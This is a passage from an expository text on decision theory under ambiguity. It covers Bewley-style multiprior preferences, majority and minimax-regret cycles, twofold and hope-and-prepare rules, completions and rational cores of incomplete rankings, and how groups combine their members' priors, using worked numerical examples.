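Requiring both tests guarantees constant-bound transitivity instead. Suppose that x and y are constant acts and that, under both tests, x is at least as good as f and f is at least as good as y. Then all members of some panel think f is at least as good as y. By the every-panel test, some member of that panel also thinks x is at least as good as f, and therefore at least as good as y. Everyone ranks constant acts the same way, so everyone thinks x is at least as good as y.

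The table applies these procedures to panels A and B.

| Comparison | Unanimous-panel test | Every-panel test | Accepting either | Requiring both | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on state 1 and bet on state 2 | incomparable | tie | tie | incomparable | tie |
| Bet on state 3 and a sure 0.3 | tie | incomparable | tie | incomparable | bet better |

The rule in the last column uses the size of the advantages as well as their direction. For the unanimous-panel test, it takes each panel's smallest advantage of a over b and keeps the largest of these. For the every-panel test, it takes each panel's largest advantage and keeps the smallest. It ranks a at least as good as b when the average of the two results is zero or more. For the bet on the third state against a sure amount c, the results are 0.6 − c and 0.1 − c, which average 0.35 − c, so the bet is worth exactly 0.35.

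Averaging satisfies both axioms. Exchanging a and b swaps the two results and reverses their signs, so the average changes sign and is zero or above for at least one of the two acts. Each act also ties with exactly one constant act, so the limits cannot cross. But the weights have to be equal. With a weight of 0.7 on the unanimous-panel result, the bets on the first two states become incomparable again, and the bet on the third state ties with both 0.3 and 0.4.

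Nakamura and Yanagita's main theorems show that a generalised Bewley preference is complete exactly when accepting either test reproduces it for some choice of panels. It satisfies constant-bound transitivity exactly when requiring both tests reproduces it, and it satisfies both axioms exactly when averaging does. The panels in these theorems need not be the ones the person started with, so the results describe the person's rankings but do not show that the person reaches them by these steps.

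If C is the only panel, the unanimous-panel test is the unanimity rule and the every-panel test is the some-prior rule. Requiring only one of the tests to pass then gives the some-prior rule, and requiring both gives the unanimity rule. Averaging the two gives a different rule, a form of regret minimisation.

### Why two states are not enough for a cycle

Nakamura and Yanagita also give conditions on the panels, with each panel including all averages of its members' priors. Including these averages never changes whether a panel is unanimous. The unanimous-panel test satisfies constant-bound transitivity exactly when every two panels have a prior in common. It is complete exactly when, for every pair of acts, at least one panel has no members with opposite strict preferences.

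With two states, these conditions leave only one prior. A prior is then a single number, the probability of the first state, and each panel covers an interval of such numbers. If every two panels share a prior, the highest lower end cannot lie above the lowest upper end. If no pair of acts splits every panel, no number lies strictly inside all the intervals, so the highest lower end cannot lie below the lowest upper end. The two ends are therefore equal, and the person ranks all acts by expected utility under that prior. For rankings of this form with two states, constant-bound transitivity and completeness are as demanding as full transitivity and completeness.

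The same thing happens with majority voting. Suppose there are two states, and three advisers give the first state probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The advantage of one act over another is linear in this probability, so it changes sign at most once. The middle adviser therefore always agrees with at least one of the others, and majority voting follows the middle adviser. With three states, there may be no middle adviser, so majority voting can cycle.

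### The majority cycle

The advisers with priors p1, p2 and p3 order the three acts as follows.

| Prior | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | f (3.4) | h (2.7) | g (2) |
| p2 | g (2) | f (1.3) | h (0.6) |
| p3 | h (2.7) | g (2) | f (1.3) |

Two of the three advisers prefer f to h (p1 and p2), two prefer h to g (p1 and p3), and two prefer g to f (p2 and p3). Majority voting therefore strictly ranks f over h, h over g and g over f. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits the Marquis de Condorcet with first pointing out this problem with majority rule, in 1785. Condorcet's voters differ in what they want, whereas these advisers have the same utilities and differ only about probabilities.

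Majority voting among three advisers is a generalised Bewley preference in which each pair of advisers forms a panel. Any two pairs have an adviser in common, so the rule satisfies constant-bound transitivity. The rule is complete because, with only two acts to choose between, at least two of the three advisers must agree. It also satisfies independence, because mixing both acts with a third shrinks each adviser's margin in the same proportion and changes no votes.

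The cycle doesn't violate constant-bound transitivity because two of its three acts are uncertain. In a vote against constant acts, each act's value is the middle one of its three expected utilities, which is 1.3 for f, 2 for g and 2.7 for h. These values rank h first and f last, yet f beats h in a direct vote, with p3 outvoted. A sure 1.3 ties with f, f beats h, and h ties with a sure 2.7, but the axiom doesn't cover a chain that passes through two uncertain acts.

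A strict cycle is more dangerous for the person than the ties of the some-prior rule. In each comparison in the cycle, both advisers in the majority favor the winner by a margin of 0.7. A person who holds g would therefore pay 0.5 in every state to swap it for h, then 0.5 more to swap h for f, and 0.5 more to swap f for g. They end up with g again, having lost 1.5 for certain. Bewley's inertia assumption does not prevent this, because the person strictly prefers the new act in each swap.

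Majority voting also violates *favourable mixing*, the axiom that Lehrer and Teper add to the complete generalised Bewley preferences to derive the some-prior rule. Suppose f is worse than g, but mixing f with some third act makes it at least as good as g. The axiom requires that putting more of the third act into the mixture keeps it at least as good. Under majority voting, f = (4, 1, 1) and the reversed bet (1, 1, 4) both lose to g, because the adviser with the median valuation values each at 1.3. Their half-and-half mixture, (2.5, 1, 2.5), is worth 2.35 under p1 and p3 and beats g. But a mixture with nine parts of the reversed bet to one part of f has a median valuation of only 1.51, and it loses. Two acts that are each worse than g can thus combine into one that is better, which the some-prior rule does not allow.

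### The regret cycle

Planners who lack probabilities often compare options by regret, which is how far an option's result in a scenario falls short of the best result available in that scenario. The *minimax regret* rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, report that National Grid in the UK uses the rule each year in deciding which reinforcements of the electricity network to start.

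The attraction of minimax regret is that it ignores losses that no decision could avoid. A planner who looks only at the worst outcome may choose entirely on the basis of a disaster scenario, even if all the options do about equally badly in it. Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, with each cost drawn between 0 and 1. Minimizing the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.3429, and minimizing the worst regret gave 0.3286.

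The rule can be applied to a set of priors C by treating each prior as a scenario and an act's expected utility under that prior as the result. Suppose a and b are the only acts on offer, and each is better under some prior. The largest regret from choosing b is the highest value of Eₚ(a) − Eₚ(b), and the largest regret from choosing a is minus the lowest value of that difference. So a beats b when the sum of the highest and lowest differences is positive. Averaging gives the same result when C is the only panel.

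For f against g, the differences run from −0.7 to 1.4. Choosing f risks a regret of 0.7 and choosing g risks 1.4, so f wins. By the same numbers, g beats h and h beats f. Pairwise minimax regret therefore also ranks the acts in a strict cycle, but in the opposite direction from majority voting. In each pair, one adviser strongly prefers one act and the other two mildly prefer its rival. Majority voting counts only the number of supporters, so it picks the rival, while minimax regret picks the act with the one strong supporter. Anderson and Zachary construct a similar cycle with three options and three scenarios.

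Pairwise minimax regret satisfies the same axioms as majority voting. Its panels are three half-sized copies of the triangle C, one at each corner. For example, the panel at p1 has corners p1, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.1, 0.45), where the expected utility of f exceeds that of g by 1.4, 0.35 and 0.35 respectively. Every two panels touch at the midpoint of an edge of C, so they share a prior. The constant acts that tie with f, g and h are worth 2.35, 2 and 1.65, yet h beats f.

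Comparing all the acts at once does not produce a cycle, but the outcome depends on which acts are on offer. With f, g and h available, each has a largest regret of 1.4, so they tie. If the person can also choose (6, 0, 0), the largest regrets are 1.4 for f, 2.8 for g, and 2.1 for both h and the new act, so f is chosen. Adding (0, 0, 6) instead makes h the choice. Neither added act is itself chosen. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is the sole best in some scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitable extra option. They warn that a firm bidding for a project could exploit this. They also show that, with three or more options, a rule based on regrets can be immune to such additions only if it amounts to minimising expected cost under a single probability distribution.

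Such cycles can also arise with a single prior. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) discusses the regret theory of Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, in which a person compares two acts state by state and gives large differences more than proportional weight. Suppose each state has probability one third, so that f, g and h all have an expected utility of 2. Act f gives 2 more than g in one state and 1 less in each of the others. If a difference of 2 counts for more than twice as much as a difference of 1, the person prefers f to g, and likewise g to h and h to f.

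Majority voting and Loomes and Sugden's rule can produce cycles, but Nishimura and Ok show that each extends a transitive core of obvious rankings, such as those on which all voters agree. If a is at least as good as b by either rule, and b is obviously at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c by that rule. Cycles can therefore arise only among comparisons on which the person has grounds for doubt.

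A ranking can also have gaps and strict cycles at once. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds departures from both completeness and transitivity in its experimental data, and says the theory lacks an independence-based model that allows both. Generalised Bewley preferences appear to be such a model. Suppose each of the three advisers has a small range of priors around their corner of C instead of a single prior, and any two advisers can form a panel. The cycle among f, g and h remains because its margins are large. But when one adviser is close to indifferent between two acts and the other two disagree, no panel is unanimous, so the person cannot rank the two acts.

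### Rules that compare ranges

The unanimity rule is the only fully transitive rule that satisfies the shared core of axioms, so any other such rule must give up one of them. Two recent proposals give up independence. Both reduce each act to the range of its expected utilities over the prior set and then compare the ranges. In the running example, the ranges are 1.3 to 3.4 for f, the single value 2 for g, and 0.6 to 2.7 for h.

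*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a is better than b only when the worst case of a is better than the best case of b. These *twofold preferences* rank nothing in the running example because all three ranges overlap.

Under twofold preferences, an act may not be preferred to an inferior copy of itself. The act f⁻ = (3.9, 0.9, 0.9) is f with 0.1 removed in every state. Its range, 1.2 to 3.3, overlaps with that of f, so the two acts are incomparable. For f to be preferred, the copy would have to be worse by more than 2.1 in every state, the whole width of the range. Independence fails as well. The improved constant act g⁺, worth 2.1, is preferred to g, but mixing each half and half with f gives ranges of 1.70 to 2.75 and 1.65 to 2.70, which overlap, so the mixtures are incomparable. Echenique and colleagues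 prove that twofold preferences satisfy either independence or the requirement to prefer an act that is better in every state only when they reduce to expected utility with a single prior.

This objection is not fatal, because the rule is meant for people who know roughly what an option can lead to but not how its results depend on the state. The ancient Romans, for instance, added wine to water for sanitary reasons without knowing about micro-organisms. Someone with only this practical knowledge has a range for each option but cannot match the ranges prior by prior.

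The unanimity rule and twofold preferences differ in sealed-bid auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true valuation is never worse than any other bid, yet people in experiments often bid something else. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to a bidder who wins ties and holds two priors. Under the first, the highest rival bid is equally likely to be 4 or 12, and under the second it is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Bidding 10 has an expected gain of 3 under the first prior and 1 under the second, while bidding 12 has an expected gain of 2 and 0. Bidding 10 is better by 1 under each prior, so the unanimity rule favours it. But the ranges 1 to 3 and 0 to 2 overlap, so twofold preferences do not exclude bidding 12. They do exclude a bid of 3, which never wins and so yields 0. Echenique and colleagues show that the bids that survive form an interval around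 the true valuation, and that every bid survives if the bidder considers all priors possible.

Under the axiom that distinguishes twofold preferences, two acts that are both incomparable with the same constant act must be incomparable with each other. So if someone can rank two acts, some constant act helps to separate them.

*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) sets a weaker requirement. Under its *hope-and-prepare preferences*, a is at least as good as b when a's worst case is at least as good as b's worst case and a's best case is at least as good as b's best case. This ranks f above h, since f has the better worst case (1.3 against 0.6) and the better best case (3.4 against 2.7). The constant act g is incomparable with both, because it has a better worst case and a poorer best case than either. Twofold preferences forbid ranking f above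 h when both are incomparable with the same constant act.

The axiom behind this requires f to be better than h if two conditions hold. First, f is incomparable with some constant act x that is better than h. Second, h is incomparable with some constant act y that is worse than f. A sure 3 can serve as x, since it lies inside the range of f and above the range of h. A sure 1 can serve as y, since it lies inside the range of h and below the range of f.

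Bardier and colleagues defend the rule as a better compromise between conviction and decisiveness. Commentators on the American basketball draft describe young players by their "ceiling" and "floor". A team that ranked one player above another only when every scenario favoured the first might be able to single out a rare talent, such as Victor Wembanyama in 2023, but nobody in a more even year. It would rank many more players if it compared ceilings with ceilings and floors with floors.

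The drawback is that the rule ranks f above h even though h is better by 1.4 under p3. The worst case of h occurs under p2 and the worst case of f under both p2 and p3, so the rule never compares the two acts under p3. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the prior set represents. If it records evidence, the person prefers f even though h is better under a prior that the evidence has not ruled out. If it only summarises preferences, the ranking of f above h is one more preference to summarise, and a set chosen to fit the unanimity rule need not be the right set for the worst-case rule.

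The rule can also make a person exactly indifferent between two very different bets. The acts (4, 1, 1) and (1, 4, 1) have the same range, although their expected values differ by 2.1 under p1 and by 2.1 in the opposite direction under p2. Independence fails here too. Mixing each of f and h half and half with (0, 3, 0) gives (2, 2, 0.5) and a constant 1.5. This removes all the uncertainty from h but leaves f with a range of 0.8 to 1.85, so the person can no longer rank the two.

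In the general version of both rules, the person may use one set of priors for worst cases and another, overlapping set for best cases. Echenique and colleagues suggest that a cautious doctor might use a larger set of priors to judge a new medical treatment than to judge the established one. The larger the set for worst cases, the harder it is for the new treatment to be preferred.

### How many pairs each rule ranks

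When the three transitive rules share one set of priors, every twofold ranking is also a unanimity ranking, and every unanimity ranking is also a hope-and-prepare ranking. The first holds because if the worst case of a is better than the best case of b, then a is better than b under every prior. The second holds because if a is at least as good as b under every prior, then the worst case of a is at least as good as the worst case of b, and the same is true of their best cases. Hope-and-prepare preferences may also include rankings that the unanimity rule does not.

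The table compares them with the two cyclic rules. Each entry gives the better act, or a dash if the rule cannot rank the pair.

| Pair | Twofold | Unanimity | Hope-and-prepare | Majority of p1, p2, p3 | Pairwise minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f and g | – | – | – | g | f |
| g and h | – | – | – | h | g |
| h and f | – | – | f | f | h |
| f and f⁻ | – | f | f | f | f |
| g⁺ and g | g⁺ | g⁺ | g⁺ | g⁺ | g⁺ |

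Except for ties at the boundary, the three transitive rules agree whenever one of the acts is constant. When both acts are uncertain, the rules can differ widely. For example, to overtake f, h would have to gain more than 2.8 in every state under twofold preferences, but only 0.7 under either of the other two rules.

The two rules that rank every pair disagree on all three comparisons among f, g and h, so a cyclic ranking depends heavily on how the person counts the advisers. Hope-and-prepare preferences add only one ranking here to those of the unanimity rule. They put f above h, as does every weighted average of the worst and best cases, by 0.7.

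## What a complete and transitive ranking can keep

A person who follows the unanimity rule and has to choose among f, g and h needs a ranking without gaps. At least one always exists, because every transitive ranking with gaps has a completion. This follows from the *order-extension theorem*, which Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930.

The proof fills one gap at a time. Suppose acts a and b are incomparable, and we declare a better. Transitivity then puts every act x that is at least as good as a above every act y that b is at least as good as. This cannot reverse an old ranking. If y had already been at least as good as x, then b would have been at least as good as y, y as x, and x as a. By transitivity, b would have been at least as good as a, contradicting the assumption that they were incomparable. Repeating the step removes every gap. With infinitely many acts this takes the axiom of choice,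 so the proof shows that a completion exists without constructing one.

The original ranking gives no reason to prefer one completion over another, so a person who defends a particular completion has to appeal to something else. Three acts can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, and each of these orders belongs to some completion of the unanimity rule with prior set C. Nishimura notes that any transitive ranking consists of the judgements that some family of complete and transitive rankings share. For the unanimity rule, one such family is the set of expected-utility rankings for the priors in C.

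### Proving a judgement and defending one

Gilboa and colleagues use the incomplete ranking to represent objectively rational choices and its completion to represent subjectively rational ones. A choice is *objectively rational* if the person can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong.

They compare the objective standard to having a proof. The proof may start from scientific facts and statistical evidence, and it may use axioms such as transitivity as rules of inference. For example, proofs that a is at least as good as b and that b is at least as good as c together prove that a is at least as good as c. The objective ranking contains every comparison the person can prove, and it is incomplete where there is no proof either way. The subjective standard applies to the person's choices taken together, which meet it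 if they don't lead to a contradiction. Someone who strictly prefers f to g, g to h and h to f fails the subjective standard, because others can point to the cycle.

Gilboa and colleagues concede that "intersubjective" would be more precise than "objective", since the standard concerns what persuades people rather than an external truth. They also accept that the axioms people find persuasive may vary with culture and personality.

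In the running example, a person can prove that f is better than f⁻, which pays 0.1 less in every state, but there is no proof that either f or g is better than the other. A critic who cites p1 cannot show that choosing g was a mistake, because p2 supports that choice and the evidence has not ruled p2 out.

*Consistency* requires the completed ranking to rank a at least as good as b whenever the unanimity rule does. A person who claimed that b was strictly better could be refuted by the proof that a is at least as good.

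Consistency requires a completion to keep every "at least as good as" ranking, but not every "better than" ranking. The unanimity rule ranks k = (6, 1, 6) strictly above g, although the two tie under p2. Judging by the worst case gives both acts a value of 2, a tie that consistency allows. Indifference between all acts also satisfies consistency, since it makes every act at least as good as every other. To exclude this, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, require a completion to keep every strict preference between constant acts.

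Even with that addition, the definition allows some odd rankings. Suppose someone values an act at 2 if 2 lies within its range of expected utilities across the priors, and otherwise at the nearest value in that range. This ranking is complete, transitive and consistent, and it ranks constant acts correctly. But it values both f and f⁻ at 2, even though f gives a better outcome in every state.

### The limits on any completion

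Consistency constrains the ranking more when one of the two acts is constant. The expected utility of f runs from 1.3 to 3.4 over C, so a completed ranking must put f at least as high as a sure 1.3 and no higher than a sure 3.4. If the ranking is also continuous, a constant act with utility between 1.3 and 3.4 ties with f. Only one does, because the ranking is strict among constant acts. The value of f, written V(f), is the utility of that constant act.

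The same reasoning applies to every act, and any number between two limits is a weighted average of them. So for each act a there is a weight α(a) between 0 and 1 such that

V(a) = α(a) × (lowest expected utility of a) + (1 − α(a)) × (highest expected utility of a).

Danan and colleagues prove that every transitive and continuous completion of the unanimity rule takes this form. The weight may differ from act to act, and they interpret it as how cautiously the person evaluates the act. A weight of 1 for every act gives the worst-case ranking.

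That interpretation can mislead. Someone who gives each state a probability of one third values f, g and h at 2. The corresponding weight is 2/3 for f, whose range is 1.3 to 3.4, and 1/3 for h, whose range is 0.6 to 2.7. The weight shows only where the value falls in the range, and this person is not twice as cautious about f as about h.

Without continuity, an act may not tie with any constant act. Suppose acts are ranked by expected utility under p1, with ties broken by expected utility under p2. The act (1, 10, 2) has expected utility 2 under p1 and 8.3 under p2, so it ranks above a sure 2 but below every constant act worth more than 2.

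In *Incomplete Variational Preferences*, Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin (2017) call the ends of the range an act's lower and upper certainty equivalents. They propose to detect incompleteness by asking how far an act must improve or worsen before the person can rank it. With the prior set C, f must gain 0.7 in every state before it is at least as good as g, and lose 1.4 before g is at least as good as f. If the person's ranking were complete, the two thresholds would coincide. Here they are 2.1 apart, and completing the ranking means choosing one point in this interval, which the priors do not determine.

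Danan and colleagues point out that, besides keeping each value inside its range, the weights must value a at least as highly as b whenever the unanimity rule ranks a at least as good as b. Setting α(f) = 1 and α(f⁻) = 0 violates this condition, because it values f at 1.3 and f⁻ at 3.3 although every prior ranks f above f⁻. Using the same weight for every act always meets the condition, because an act that does at least as well as another under every prior also has at least as high a worst case and best case.

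### Independence or several priors

Suppose the completed ranking also satisfies independence. It is complete, transitive and continuous, and it respects improvements in every state because all priors favour them. By the half-space argument, the person then ranks acts by expected utility under a single prior.

Consistency requires this prior to belong to C. Suppose the person used (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) instead. A bet that pays 1 in the first state and 0 otherwise would be worth 0.05, so the person would prefer a sure 0.07. But every prior in C gives the first state a probability of at least 0.1, so the unanimity rule ranks the bet higher. Any prior outside C leads to a similar conflict, because C is closed and convex, so a flat surface separates it from any point outside. As Gilboa and colleagues put it, the set shrinks to one of its members.

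The weights show why several priors conflict with independence. Under independence, the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts, because the person can replace each act with the constant act that ties with it. An equal mixture of f = (4, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 3) gives a sure 2, so the values of the two acts must add up to 4. Since their ranges are 1.3 to 3.4 and 0.6 to 2.7, this holds only if their weights add up to 1, so someone who values f at its worst case must value (0, 3, 3) at its best case.

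A weight of ½ for every act works for this pair but fails for f, (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4). Mixing these three in equal parts gives a sure 2, so independence requires their values to average 2. Each has a range of 1.3 to 3.4 and is therefore worth 2.35 at a weight of ½. A common weight for the three would have to be 2/3. So nobody can use one weight for all acts, hold the set C and satisfy independence.

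A person who wants a complete, transitive, continuous and consistent ranking therefore has to give up independence or pick a prior. Small examples show the drawbacks of each choice.

Without independence, mixing two acts with the same third act can reverse the preference between them. Judged by the worst case, a sure 1.5 is better than f, which is worth 1.3. Mixed half and half with (0, 3, 3), f becomes a sure 2, while the sure 1.5 becomes (0.75, 2.25, 2.25). The mixture with f is now better, because the other is worth 1.05 in the worst case.

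Gilboa and colleagues think that a reasonable person can accept such reversals. If someone has a proof that a is at least as good as b, the usual argument for independence extends the proof to the mixtures, so independence should hold for objective judgements. A judgement that only fills a gap has no proof to extend. This defence applies to the reversal above, because the priors disagree about f and a sure 1.5 from the start. The person preferred the sure 1.5 for its certainty, and after the mixing the other act offers certainty.

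Picking a prior keeps independence, but the ranking can depend on small differences in probability. Under (0.34, 0.34, 0.32), f is worth 2.02, g is worth 2 and h is worth 1.98. Moving 0.02 of probability from the first state to the third leaves g and h unchanged but lowers f to 1.96, moving it from first to last. Other priors in C produce the remaining four strict orders, so independence alone does not rule out any strict order of the three acts.

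A single prior can preserve more of the original ranking's strict judgements than judging by the worst case does. Every prior in the interior of C is a weighted average of p1, p2 and p3 with positive weight on each. If an act does at least as well as another under all three and better under at least one, it does better under the average. Ranking acts by an interior prior therefore keeps every strict judgement of the unanimity rule, including k above g, which judging by the worst case loses. A prior on the edge of C may not keep them all, since k and g tie under p2.

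### Repairing an intransitive ranking

The some-prior rule gives a complete ranking that is not transitive. The obvious repair is to take its *transitive closure*, which adds the comparisons that transitivity requires. If a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a also counts as at least as good as c, and so on along chains of any length.

For the some-prior rule, the closure is nearly useless. The act f ties with a sure 1.3 and a sure 3.4, so the closure makes these two constant acts tie. Longer chains link amounts that are much further apart. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 10. A bet worth 0.1 in the first state and 0 otherwise has expected utilities from 0.01 to 0.08, so it ties with a sure 0.01 and a sure 0.08. In the same way, a bet worth 0.8 in the first state links 0.08 to 0.64, and a bet worth 6.4 links 0.64 to 5.12. The acts (3.6, 10, 10), (9.2, 10, 10) and (9.9, 10, 10) then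 extend the chain to 9.36, 9.92 and 9.99, so a sure 0.01 ties with a sure 9.99 in the closure. Only a sure 0 and a sure 10 are left out, because no other act ties with either of them under the some-prior rule. If utilities are unbounded, all acts tie.

Any transitive ranking that keeps every "at least as good as" judgement of the some-prior rule contains this closure, so a useful repair has to remove some of those judgements. There is no unique way to remove as few as possible while making the rest satisfy transitivity and independence. The some-prior ranking contains the expected-utility rankings under both p1 and p2. No transitive part of it contains both, since together they would make g at least as good as g⁺, which is true under no prior. Each prior in C gives its own answer, so the person still has to choose a prior.

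Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, ask instead which judgements the person can be sure of. In their test, if the person ranks a at least as good as b, perhaps hesitantly, and is sure that b is at least as good as c, then the person should rank a at least as good as c. The same applies if the sure judgement comes first. The transitive core is the largest set of judgements that combine with the whole ranking in this way. For complete rankings, it is the same as the one Nishimura derived from six conditions. If the sure judgements must also satisfy independence, the result is the *rational core*.

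The transitive core and the rational core of the some-prior rule are both the unanimity rule with the same priors. The comparison of f and g illustrated this for the transitive core. The rational core is no smaller than the transitive core because the unanimity rule satisfies independence.

The transitive core can keep comparisons that lie in a cycle. Nishimura gives the example of options numbered from 1 to N, where a higher number always beats a lower one, except that option 1 beats option N. Every comparison is part of some cycle. For instance, 3 beats 2, 2 beats 1, 1 beats N, and N beats 3. The transitive core keeps the order of options 2 to N − 1 and drops only the comparisons that involve option 1 or option N.

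Majority voting among p1, p2 and p3 has the same core as the some-prior rule. Suppose a beats b by majority, but b is better under p3. Then some act c is better than both under p1, worse than both under p2 and between them under p3, so c beats a and b beats c. This cycle keeps the ranking of a over b out of the core. Pairwise minimax regret, another intransitive rule, has a larger core, which is the unanimity rule for the smaller triangle that joins the midpoints of C's edges. That core ranks (6, 6, 0) above g, although g is better by 0.8 under p3, because the advantage of 3.4 under each of the other corners always outweighs that difference. If C records evidence, the core of the regret rule therefore loses some of it.

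Computing the rational core means first taking the transitive core and then keeping only the judgements that survive mixing with every third act. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok show that reversing these steps can give the wrong result. They use the version of the some-prior rule in which a prior can justify a choice only if the advantage exceeds that prior's penalty. In their example, every prior has a finite penalty, which is zero only for one reference prior. Mixing shrinks the advantage of one act over another but not the penalties, so after enough mixing only the reference prior can justify a choice. Applying the mixing test first therefore leaves a complete ranking by expected utility under the reference prior, whereas taking the transitive core first leaves only the cases where one act does at least as well in every state.

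The cores also show how much of the original ranking can be recovered from its completion. The rational core of the worst-case ranking over C is the unanimity rule over C, so an observer who sees only the completed ranking can recover the whole prior set. A ranking by a single prior is its own core, so the other priors cannot be recovered from it. Gilboa and colleagues therefore treat the objective and subjective rankings as separate data, since someone who settles on one prior may still know which judgements have a proof and which do not.

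Nishimura regards intransitive choices as mistakes by a person with an underlying complete and transitive ranking, and the core as the best guess at that ranking. This fits someone who cannot taste a single grain of sugar. It assumes too much about someone with several priors, who may have no hidden ranking of f and g. In either case the core leaves f, g and h unranked, so it is not a completion. The person who started with ties now faces the choice between independence and several priors.

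### When the priors belong to different people

Priors often come from several people, such as expert advisers or national governments, and a group may have to combine its members' opinions as well as complete a ranking. Danan and colleagues give the example of a European climate policy. The French government thinks the probability that global warming reaches 4°C under the policy is between 10 and 50 per cent, and the British government thinks it is between 40 and 60 per cent. The European Commission has to decide which probabilities to use.

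They begin with a version of the Pareto principle, which says that if every member's priors all favour one policy over another, the group's priors should too. They assume that the members and the group all follow the unanimity rule, and that each member cares about some difference in outcomes that matters to no other member. The principle then holds only if the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and the group uses only priors that every member with a positive weight finds plausible. The Commission's probabilities must therefore stay between 40 and 50 per cent.

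To see why, suppose a contract affects only Britain. It is worth 1 to Britain if warming reaches 4°C, and costs Britain 0.4 whether or not that happens. Britain finds the contract at least as good as no contract under all its priors, and France is indifferent, so the Commission must also find it at least as good. But the contract has an expected loss of 0.25 if the probability of 4°C is 15 per cent, so the Commission cannot allow that probability. Contracts that affect only France rule out probabilities above 50 per cent in the same way.

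If the French range were 10 to 30 per cent, the two ranges would not overlap, and the Commission would have to give one government no weight. Agreements like this one cause the problem. Britain pays France 0.35 for a ticket worth 1 if warming reaches 4°C, and each side pays 0.01 to draw up the contract. Each expects to gain at least 0.04, yet with equal weights the group loses 0.02 whatever happens. Both governments accept the bet only because they disagree about how likely that warming is, which economists call *spurious unanimity*.

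Danan and colleagues therefore restrict the principle to policies whose possible outcomes all members value in the same way. Under this weaker principle, the group may use any weighted average of priors that its members find plausible. The Commission's limits become 10 and 60 per cent, whichever French range is used. The three advisers with priors p1, p2 and p3 have the same utilities, so a decision maker who listens to them may use any set of priors inside C. Using the whole triangle gives the unanimity rule, and using a single average gives expected utility.

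These limits are all upper bounds on the group's set. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, look for a lower bound by also considering the members who withhold judgement. They propose that if no member finds one policy at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either.

This principle conflicts with almost any way of giving weight to several people. Suppose two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In state A the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in state B it is worth −70 to Ann and 30 to Bob. Both think the probability of state A lies between 0.2 and 0.8. For each of them, the expected utility of the reform ranges from −50 to 10, so neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform. Under the principle, the group must not find it at least as good either. But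 if Ann and Bob get equal weight, the reform's average utility is −20 in both states, so the status quo is better under every prior.

Ann withholds judgement because state A may be likely, and Bob does so because state B may be. Their agreement is spurious, even though they have the same set of priors. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if a group satisfies the principle and gives positive weight to more than one person, all those people must share a single, precise prior. Without such a shared prior, one person's tastes must decide everything.

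They then restrict the principle to policies that everyone values alike. If the reform is worth 30 in state A and −70 in state B to both politicians, it is better than the status quo only if state A has a probability above 0.7. Ann's range is now 0.6 to 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2 to 0.3. Neither finds the reform at least as good as the status quo, because Ann's range includes probabilities below 0.7 and Bob's lies entirely below it. The upper bound would still allow the group to adopt 0.8 as its only prior and accept the reform, but the restricted principle rules this out. Whichever plausible prior one picks for each member, the group's set must contain some weighted average of those priors. If Ann's prior is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.3, the group needs at least one probability between 0.3 and 0.6.

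The group must therefore keep every prior that all its members find plausible. For the Commission, this means the whole range from 40 to 50 per cent. Under the unrestricted principle of Danan and colleagues, it can use no prior outside that range, so a Commission that accepts both requirements must use exactly this range.

### Whether to combine opinions before completing

Suppose Ann and Bob, again with the range 0.2 to 0.8 for the probability of state A, each complete their own ranking before the group meets, and both rank options by their lowest expected utility over that range. A new project is worth 100 to Ann and 0 to Bob in state A, and the reverse in state B. The alternative gives each of them a sure 30. The project's lowest expected utility is 20 for each of them, so both prefer the sure 30. But the project gives them 100 in total in either state, and the alternative gives them 60.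 The group must therefore either override a unanimous preference or choose the option that is certain to give the two of them less in total, even though they have the same priors and the same attitude to uncertainty.

If the two members use their unanimity rankings, the clash disappears. The project is worth between 20 and 80 to each of them, so neither ranks it against a sure 30, and the group is free to choose the project. Danan and colleagues cite several proofs that when tastes differ and members have complete rankings that react to uncertainty in this way, a group cannot respect all unanimous preferences, even if everyone holds the same beliefs. They recommend using the mixing test above to extract the unanimity ranking from each member's complete ranking, then combining only the unanimity rankings.

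The case for combining first assumes that Ann's and Bob's preference for the sure 30 is spurious, because Ann fears state B, Bob fears state A, and these fears cannot both come true. Someone who thinks people are entitled to their caution, whatever the reason for it, will not find this convincing, since combining first imposes on both members an option that each would refuse.

The group may still need a complete ranking afterwards. A single prior sometimes works. When Ann and Bob share tastes but have separate ranges, for example, any probability between 0.3 and 0.6 will do. A single prior doesn't work for the Commission, which has to keep every probability from 40 to 50 per cent. More generally, when no member can rank two policies that all members value alike, the group can't rank them either under Kurata and Nakamura's restricted principle, but a complete ranking has to. They suggest treating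 the combined incomplete ranking as the group's objective judgement and completing it as a separate step. The completed ranking violates the principle, but its rational core still satisfies it.

The conditions of Danan and colleagues and of Kurata and Nakamura do not determine how cautious the group should be in that step. The theorems fix the group's tastes and limit its priors without using the members' own weights on the worst case. If the group's probabilities that warming reaches 4°C range from 40 to 50 per cent, the choice of weight changes the value of a ticket that pays 1 in that event by at most 0.1. If they range from 10 to 60 per cent, it changes the value by up to 0.5, and two very cautious governments could be bound by a Commission that considers only the best case.

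## Completing by caution: judging acts by their worst case

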